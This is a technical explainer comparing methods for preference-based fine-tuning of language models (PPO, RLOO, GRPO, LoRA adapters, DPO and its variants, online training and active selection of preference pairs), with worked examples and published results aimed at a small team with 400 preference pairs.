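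PPO may also have been a weak baseline. On HH, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Unusually short answers were a sign of failed training in Lin and colleagues' PPO runs. The ten-point lead on TL;DR is probably a fairer estimate of RLOO's advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human raters and did not test for over-optimisation of the reward model.

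### When a critic still pays

Critic-free training became the norm after DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. GRPO caught up as batches grew, and overtook the versions of PPO that relied most on the critic.

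Their explanation separates two kinds of error. Noise averages out in a larger batch, but the bias from a critic's mistakes does not. If c measures how well a method's average update lines up with the ideal direction, and ν measures its noise, then an update from B answers has an expected alignment of roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 answers, PPO's alignment is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20. With 1,024 answers, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. They are equal at about 430 answers.

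On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its critic at batches of 256 answers, and overtook the version that relied most on it at 1,024. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch tested, and each of those results comes from a single training run. Based on estimated training compute, a critic is worth using mainly when the compute budget is small.

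That counts against the usual advice that small teams should drop the critic. But the critics in these tests had help that isn't available in a preference task such as writing to a professor, which has no reference answer. In the mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues trained the critic in advance and showed it the reference answer and a worked solution.

A team can check whether its critic is useful by measuring the critic's explained variance, which requires no labels or extra rollouts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EVPO* that the sign of this value reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the rewards. At 1 the critic's predictions are perfect, at 0 they are no better than a constant, and below 0 the critic adds noise to the update.

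### Low-rank adapters

Dropping the critic still leaves the policy's own 112 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shrinks that by freezing the model's weights and training a small correction to them. If W is a frozen matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where A is m by r, B is r by n, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 128. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, under 0.8% as many. Rank-16 adapters on every linear layer of LLaMA-7B come to about 40 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.64 GB, and the frozen model takes 14 GB. A refinement called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to four bits, which lets a single GPU fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model, according to *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical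 Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026).

LoRA saves much less elsewhere, because the full-size policy still has to generate every answer and the update still passes gradients back through every layer.

Evidence on how much performance adapters lose relative to full fine-tuning comes mostly from supervised training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects several comparisons. Over more than 100 tasks with a small model, LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning. The gap was wider on code and mathematics, where adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. Performance also depended on where the adapters were placed. On LLaMA-7B, adapters on every linear layer matched full fine-tuning, while adapters on only two of the attention matrices did worse.

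Reinforcement learning seems to need less adapter capacity than supervised training. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a study in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training of LLaMA-7B, and a more recent one in which even minimal ranks performed about as well as full updates. One proposed reason is that rewards contain little information. Supervised training provides a target for every token, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer. A run with 300,000 rollouts therefore provides at most 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes. An adapter with 40 million parameters can easily store that much.

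*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, especially to the learning rate, so extra trial runs may offset some of its savings.

### One backbone for four models

Adapters also remove the need to store the reference model separately from the policy. The policy is the reference model plus an adapter, so switching the adapter off gives back the reference model. The critic and the reward model can share the same backbone, each with its own adapter and a small output layer that produces a number instead of a token.

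Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, built a version called Hydra-PPO. Their backbone learns to write answers and to score them at the same time, and the policy and critic are separate adapters on top. They compared it with PPO that uses LoRA but keeps four separate models, on LLaMA-7B and 80 GB processors:

| Per processor | LoRA-PPO | Hydra-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers processed at once | 1 | 4 |
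| Memory for models | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB |
| Memory for activations | 12.5 GB | 52.8 GB |
| Total memory | 68.0 GB | 71.1 GB |
| Time per answer | 18.75 s | 6.47 s |

Hydra-PPO uses the freed memory for larger batches, which makes it faster. Quality did not drop with the 7-billion-parameter model. Judged by GPT-4 across four datasets, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5% against the other methods, compared with 50.7% for LoRA-PPO. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Hydra-PPO did worse than LoRA-PPO, at 52.3% to 56.6%, perhaps because a small backbone has trouble learning both tasks. Making the policy and critic share a single adapter lowered quality at both sizes. Santacroce and colleagues did not run PPO with full training because it required too many resources, so their results don't show how much quality is lost by using adapters.

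Kutalev and Markoff used a simpler arrangement for models of 7 and 29 billion parameters. They used the fine-tuned model as the backbone and trained the other three models as adapters, with no joint training beforehand. They tried both full training and rank-128 adapters for the reward model and found no significant difference in quality.

Sharing a backbone weakens the original argument for GRPO, because a critic made from a rank-16 adapter adds only about 0.64 GB of memory. The critic still takes computing time and work to keep it accurate.

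### A frozen critic as the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking the Critic* for keeping the critic and removing other parts instead. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an accurate critic predicts the probability that the answer will be correct. At the end of an answer, that prediction could replace the correctness check. Their method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), freezes a trained critic and uses it as both reward and baseline. The critic can also score an answer cut off by the length limit.

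In a test on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, RFPO used 281 GPU-hours over 300 steps, compared with 388 for PPO with a checking program, mainly because RFPO had no critic to update. On four test sets, RFPO averaged 41.1%, PPO 41.8% and the model both started from 40.0%. The two methods scored close together, but PPO had gained only 1.8 points, so even a useless reward might not have scored much lower.

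"Reward-free" describes only this last stage. To train the critic, Li and colleagues first ran 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours and 563,200 answers marked by the checking program. At 107 GPU-hours saved per run, it would take more than eight runs to recover those hours, although they also produced the starting policy. GRPO would also have avoided the critic update, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with RFPO using the same checking program.

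Using the critic's raw score as the reward failed. Longer answers to the same problem scored lower even when they were equally correct, so the policy learned to cut its reasoning short. Answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. To prevent this, Li and colleagues subtracted a correction for length, estimated separately on correct and incorrect answers. They then converted the score to 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that raising it further above the threshold added no reward. With the correction but no threshold, one run peaked at 29.2% on a competition test, compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO, but it then fell to 16.2%, below where it started.

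Their stability rule may be more useful to a small team than RFPO itself. The rule is to take one gradient step per batch of answers and then generate a new batch. In their records, 23 of 29 runs with several steps per batch failed because the policy's choice of tokens became far too narrow or far too random. With one step per batch, 8 of 45 runs failed, and none of the 25 that used 1,024 answers per step did. They conclude that the update recipe, not the critic, caused the instability.

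The records only partly support that, because the runs also differed in their starting models, length limits and rewards, and the large single-step batches were mostly late runs with the improved reward. The rule also requires many rollouts. At 1,024 answers per step, 300 steps use 307,200 rollouts.

### What fits on one 80 GB processor

The team with one 80 GB processor can comfortably fit RLOO with LoRA on a shared backbone. The backbone of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, the policy's adapter about 0.6 GB and a frozen reward adapter about 0.1 GB. Generating 64 answers at once, at 1,000 tokens each including the prompt, adds about 34 GB. That leaves about 31 GB for activations, and the software can free the generation memory before the update begins. A critic adapter would also fit, but it is another network to tune, so RLOO is easier to start with.

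Larger batches take more time but not more memory, because the software can add up gradients over many small groups before changing the weights. For example, 16 groups of 64 answers make a batch of 1,024. At Hydra-PPO's measured speed, 10,000 answers would take 18 hours, and the 307,200 in Li and colleagues' recipe would take 23 days. RLOO should be faster because it has no critic to run and current software generates text faster than the 2023 code did, but the team will probably still need smaller batches or fewer steps. Runs on this scale are feasible. Verma (2026) used one or a few GPUs throughout *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mostly on tasks with automatic checks. In one of those runs, however, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

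None of this reduces the number of comparisons people have to make, and downloading other people's preference data may not help much. When Kutalev and Markoff trained a reward model on answers from a mixture of other models, it agreed with human assessors on only 56% of pairs of answers from their own model. The team has 400 preference pairs, far fewer than the 93,000 and 112,000 that Ahmadian and colleagues had for their two datasets when RLOO beat PPO.

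## Training directly on preference pairs without a reward model

RLOO with adapters fits on one processor, but the team still has to train a reward model on its 400 preference pairs and generate thousands of answers for that model to score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the RLHF objective into a loss that a developer can compute from the labelled pairs alone, much as in ordinary supervised training.

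### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a prompt x, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer. To see why no policy does better, write the reward in terms of π*. The objective for any policy π then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

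The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose only two letters to the professor are possible, a polite one with a score of 2.0 and a rude one with a score of 1.0. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. Multiplying the probabilities by e² and e¹ gives 3.69 and 1.36, which add up to a Z of 5.05. Dividing each number by Z gives the best policy, which writes the polite letter 73% of the time and the rude one 27%.

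Nobody can compute Z for real text, so DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone who knew the best policy could therefore work out the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term, β log Z(x), cancels. In the two-letter example, the logarithm of 0.73/0.5 is 0.38 and that of 0.27/0.5 is −0.62. They differ by 1.0, the original gap between the scores.

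The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown π*. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the reward model's penalty for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where h(y) is an answer's log-ratio and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The separate reward model has dropped out because the policy's log-ratios now do the job of its scores. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, log-ratios can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution itself loses nothing.

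### One pair, worked through

Suppose that partway through training the polite letter has a log-ratio of +2 and the rude one −3. The polite letter is then e², or 7.4, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the rude one is about a twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the polite letter is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

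At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. For a predicted preference of 73%, which the reward model gave with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the log-ratios would have to differ by 10, changing the relative odds of the two letters by a factor of 22,000. If each letter is 100 tokens long, a change of about 5% in the probability of each token is enough.

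Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β times one minus the predicted probability. One minus the predicted probability is 0.38 for this pair, 0.62 for a pair with a margin of −0.5, which the policy ranks in the wrong order, and under 0.01 for a pair with a margin of 5. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

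### What DPO saves and what it still needs

DPO needs no critic, reward model or rollouts. Skipping rollouts saves the most time, since they took more than 95% of PPO's training time when Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. With LoRA, the reference model takes almost no extra memory. A team can also calculate the reference model's probabilities once before training and store two numbers per pair.

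DPO needs as many human labels as training a reward model does, because it uses the same prompts, answers and preferences. Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment used a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. Unlike PPO, DPO also can't use unlabeled prompts.

Those extra prompts are less useful to a small team than they seem. When Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from a set of school mathematics problems with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on that kind of problem rose from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on general preference data, the mathematics prompts gave worse results than prompts from the reward model's own training set. A reward model fitted to 400 pairs would probably generalise even less well.

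### How DPO goes wrong

DPO can lower the probability of the answer people preferred. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so −1 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3. With −1 and −6, the preferred answer is only 37% as probable as before, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward, and this is one reason why.

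Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example of DPO favoring an answer missing from the comparisons. A reference model writes answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never writes answer 3, and the only label prefers answer 1 to answer 2. A policy that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1 and answer 3 a probability of 0.9 has the lowest possible DPO loss. RLHF would rule this policy out, because the KL penalty for answer 3 would be infinite. The danger is smaller in real language models, which give every answer some probability. But in a simulation Xu and colleagues ran with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was in none of the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23.

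The reference model in the DPO loss guards against this only through the labelled answers, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly built in. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it can't apply a KL penalty to the policy's current outputs as PPO does.

DPO also overfits to noisy labels. Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever reaching a minimum. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels, so a mislabelled pair gains influence when the policy ranks it correctly. OpenAI's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If each labeller departed from the majority view independently and with the same probability on every pair, about 16% of labels would go against the majority, or about 64 of the team's 400.

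Xu and colleagues found that the choice of pairs matters a lot on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. After DPO, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised this to 80.8%. Also removing the pairs in which both answers were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful.

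Length bias arises because a log-ratio adds up small changes over all of an answer's tokens. A 200-token answer's log-ratio reaches about +2 if each token becomes 1% more probable, while a 50-token answer needs 4% per token. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, DPO can fit many of their choices by making the policy write more. Reward models can learn the same preference, as Zheng and colleagues' Chinese one did, so training without one doesn't avoid the problem.

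An AI judge may fail to notice that a summary is too long or repetitive. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 liked longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. In one comparison with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned concision. People chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

Finally, DPO gets no feedback on new answers. Suppose the policy learns to be polite and starts every letter with a long apology. If none of the 400 pairs contains such a letter, nothing in the loss discourages it. A reward model would at least score the letter, though perhaps wrongly.

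### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, deals with the margin that never stops growing. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a target:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target difference is 5, which the two letters have already reached, so IPO leaves it unchanged. If the difference grew to 8, IPO would reduce it, while DPO would keep increasing it. IPO needs as much memory and as many labels as DPO, but it limits how far one mistaken label can push the policy. How much label noise it tolerates in practice depends on the data.

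Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, changes the kind of label. Each example is one answer that somebody marked as good or bad, such as a thumbs-up in a chat window. If h is the answer's log-ratio and z is an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model, the loss for a good answer is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h - z)\big)$$

For a bad answer, h and z swap places, and developers can weight good and bad answers differently. KTO doesn't require collecting two answers to the same prompt and having someone compare them, so it suits a team whose users already leave ratings. A team that already has comparisons gains less, because the better of two answers may still be bad and the worse may still be good. KTO still uses the reference model.

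Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, has no reference model. It adds a preference term to the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If the preferred letter has a mean of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the preference term is 0.51. The supervised term works against the fall in the preferred answer's probability. ORPO also merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, which saves a training run.

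Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), from Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, also drops the reference model, and it divides each log-probability by the answer's length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

An answer can no longer get a large score just by having many tokens. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score has to exceed the rejected answer's. With β at 2.5, γ at 0.5, and average log-probabilities of −0.6 for the preferred answer and −1.0 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.47.

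For the 400-pair team, dropping the reference model saves some computation but almost no memory. ORPO and SimPO also have no explicit link to the starting model, so the team has to limit drift with a low learning rate and few passes over the data. Ivison and colleagues noted in 2024 that comparisons of DPO with its variants had found mostly similar performance, so the type of label a team has is probably a better guide for choosing among them than benchmark scores.

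### PPO against DPO

DPO outperformed PPO in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues first trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. In 22 runs across several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of drift from the starting model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

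The dialogue comparison was a weaker test of PPO. It used a PPO model that other developers had released, and Rafailov and colleagues could not find settings at which it beat a 2.8-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained.

Xu and colleagues replied in 2024 with a better-tuned PPO. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), again with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%; the other 28% were ties. On SafeRLHF, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.8% for DPO, and PPO's answers were also more helpful.

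The gap between PPO and DPO was widest on programming. CodeContest is a set of competition problems, and the test allowed ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 generated programs. Code Llama with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of problems after supervised training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. However, the reward in PPO training came from running each program on test cases, which is a far better reward than any model of human taste, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare on a task such as writing letters.

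PPO's lead also depended on tuning. On APPS, another set of programming problems, PPO with a batch size of 64 cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised the score to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO scored slightly below supervised training, 29.4% compared with 30.0%. But on dialogue, PPO got a higher reward than DPO even before any of these changes.

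Ivison and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to holding the labels fixed. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs from five datasets, up to 60,908 pairs from each. Their average over 11 benchmarks started at 56.8:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
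| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won each time, by 0.7 points on average. It gained 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety but lost 2.5 on truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered much more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and dataset size did not explain the ranking. DPO reached 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, whose annotators rated qualities such as helpfulness separately, and 58.1 with 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF. Training on 811 pairs from one part of UltraFeedback left the model at 56.7, no better than where it started, while 2,339 pairs from another part brought it to 57.8. Those two subsets also differ in subject, but the results suggest that a few hundred pairs may not raise scores on a broad benchmark, so a team with a narrow goal would do better to test for that goal.

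### The same loss, online and offline

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the two differences by using IPO's loss both offline and online. Offline, the policy trained on a fixed set of labelled answers. Online, it wrote new answers, and a preference model trained on the same labels chose between them. The online version did better, even though it had no extra human information.

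The online policy did better than the offline one on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, it generally won more often against a fixed opponent, as judged by a separate "golden" preference model. Its best result was also higher, clearly on summarisation and helpfulness and by less on the other two. The researchers searched over settings for the offline version but not for the online one, so tuning doesn't explain the gap. Compute might, since they matched the two on KL divergence without matching the compute used.

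Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers convincingly explained the gap, which persisted with larger policies and with a loss that doesn't contrast two answers. The offline policy was better at telling which answer in a pair people preferred, yet it wrote worse answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore an unreliable way to monitor DPO, because it can rise while the writing gets no better.

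Training on answers similar to those the starting model would write did help the offline version. Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On SafeRLHF, their DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and 71.8% when they first fine-tuned that model on safe answers from the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO if the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable.

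DPO can also run online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop: the policy generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst form a pair, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair before the loop repeats. This needs no critic, but it brings back the reward model and the rollouts. The guide lists the absence of distribution shift as an advantage, but this holds only for the policy's training pairs, because the reward model still has to score answers unlike those it was trained on.

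Xu and colleagues' version, which repeated the cycle in a few large rounds, closed part of the gap. On HH-RLHF, PPO's lead narrowed, with GPT-4 judging its responses better in 36% of comparisons and worse in 28%. On SafeRLHF, the repeated DPO matched PPO on safety but was still well behind on helpfulness. On the programming problems, it still did worse than supervised training.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

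Later work mostly accepts that online training has an advantage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that online methods may often do better, but argues that offline methods are still worth exploring, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary for getting the most out of a model, but they rely on Xu and colleagues' 42% to 30% result from 2024 rather than a new test.

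*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Across five automatic metrics, online DPO had win rates of 60.0% to 82.5% against the original model, and offline DPO had win rates of 57.1% to 73.3%. Online DPO's win rate was higher on every metric, by 3 to 19 points.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a protein structure prediction model, limiting how many times the model's output could be scored. It measured quality by TM-score, which rates the similarity of two structures from 0 to 1. With 1,000 scorings, online DPO reached an average of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many scorings were allowed. With 100 scorings, the difference was negligible. The experiment covered only one protein, and online DPO used its scorings on new outputs, which in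 RLHF would mean asking people for labels again during training. But the result suggests that online DPO needs a minimum amount of feedback to outperform offline DPO.

Offline training also remains attractive when each rollout takes a lot of computation. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it for research agents, models that carry out long series of searches before answering. A language model scored several attempts at each task, and pairing the two best with the two worst gave four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The agent made all its attempts before DPO began, so training required no new rollouts. This saves computation and human labour but depends on a competent AI judge.

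### When the difference matters to a small team

DPO is the sensible first run for the team with 400 pairs. Three passes over its pairs of 1,000-token answers come to 2.4 million tokens, which one GPU can process in well under an hour. Generating 10,000 rollouts at Hydra-PPO's speed would take an estimated 18 hours. The team has time to try several values of β, and should, because published values vary. Ivison and colleagues settled on 0.01 after testing values up to 0.1.

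The team would also struggle to measure what it lost by using DPO instead of PPO. If each tie counts as half a win, PPO's win rate against DPO on dialogue is 56%. Detecting a lead of that size reliably takes nearly 400 comparisons, as many as the team has for training.

Online training becomes worthwhile when the team has spare compute and a trustworthy way to score new answers. Tang and colleagues' result means that the same human labels can produce more improvement if the policy keeps training on its own answers, though this takes more computing time. Researchers at Google DeepMind also found updates without a reward model uncompetitive in their online setting. But Galatolo and Beloucif's 500-label classifier was weak on HH-RLHF, and training against a reward model that weak would mostly reinforce its errors. Where so few labels are enough for a reliable reward model, as they were on Nectar,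 online training is a reasonable second experiment.

If the team hasn't collected its comparisons yet, it can get some of the benefit by having its own fine-tuned model write the answers that people will compare, instead of downloading answers from other models. This takes only 800 rollouts for 400 training pairs and no additional labels.

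## Choosing which comparisons people should label

A team that collects its own comparisons usually samples two answers to each prompt and sends them to a labeller. Labelling many of these pairs wastes time. Active preference learning means asking people to label only the pairs whose labels are likely to be most informative.

### What one label can teach

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Two sampled answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A labeller's choice between them would be nearly random and reveal nothing about what people want. Two other answers were "positive" and "Neutral", and a choice between those shows which classification the labeller prefers.

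Labelling a pair with an obvious winner is wasteful too. If the reward model already gives the polite letter to the professor a 99% chance of beating a page of gibberish, the labeller will almost certainly confirm that prediction.

One way to find useful pairs is to train several reward models, or several output layers on one model, and look for pairs on which their predictions differ. Suppose half of such an ensemble makes one prediction and half makes another:

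| Pair | First half | Second half | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-identical letters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Polite letter and gibberish | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Formal letter and friendly letter | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The last column measures how much a label would reveal about which half of the ensemble is right. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks pairs whose average prediction is near 50%, so it treats the near-identical letters and the last pair alike. Choosing pairs by the variance of the ensemble's predictions distinguishes between them.

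Researchers also use criteria other than disagreement. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue that pairs for training a reward model should differ moderately in reward and together cover a wide range of answers. They also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts, which made labelling more efficient in their tests. Other researchers choose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, or prompts whose answers vary a lot.

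### One round of "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an RLHF system around ensemble disagreement and tested it on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each round starts with 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. It samples every token from its five most probable candidates.

The reward model is a copy of the language model's layers with small networks, called heads, on top. One head produces the ordinary score. Another 100 form the ensemble, and each adds the output of a trained network to that of a fixed, random one. Training makes the heads' predictions more similar where there are labels, while the fixed networks help keep them different elsewhere. Because all the heads share the copied layers, they add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

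For each of the 120 pairs, the software computes 100 preference probabilities, one per ensemble head. It sends the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance for labelling. It uses the new labels to update the backbone and the ordinary head, then freezes the backbone and updates the 100 ensemble heads.

The policy trains next. For an answer y compared with another answer y′, the update changes the log-probability of y with a weight of

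$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability that y wins, and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If the polite letter has a 73% chance of beating the rude one, their weights are +0.23 and −0.23 without the nudge. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the weights become +0.28 and −0.18.

Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version avoided it, but both gave a worse final policy. The collapse may happen because pushing down rejected answers moves probability to answers that nobody compared, as can happen in DPO. The nudge would then help by keeping more probability on answers the policy wrote. A KL penalty towards a running average of the policy's weights also limits each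 update.

Each round trains the policy on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers. It then trains on a second batch of 64 prompts, with sixteen answers each and no new labels. The next round starts from the updated policy and reward model.

### A tenfold saving with simulated labellers

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The offline version collected all its comparisons from the starting model.

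Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that saving. Asghari and colleagues also ran a version that kept the continual updates and the nudge but chose the two answers to label at random from the sixteen. It also did much better than offline RLHF, so the value of choosing pairs is the smaller gap between this version and the full system. They report savings of two to five times in earlier work on active selection, which used narrower sets of prompts.

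The experiment simulated all its human labels with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. This model scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and used that probability to draw a choice at random. The labels therefore came from a single, consistent labeller whose noise had exactly the form that the system's own reward model assumes, whereas disagreement among real people may not follow that formula.

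The same simulator also judged the final policies, on 1,000 prompts held out from training, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's flaws would also have had a higher win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that a simulator much larger than the policy makes choices complex enough for the results to carry over to people. A large simulator makes the test harder than a small one would, but it doesn't replace a test with people.

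They also project that one million labels would match a billion labels in offline RLHF, a thousandfold gain. The projection comes from fitting each method's win rate w after n labels to the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

A billion labels is 5,000 times the number of prompts available for training. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the new system's exponent b must be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold, so the thousandfold figure is very sensitive to small errors in the fit.

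Other teams can't easily check the result. The prompts came from an internal collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the result. For example, they don't publish the value of ε.

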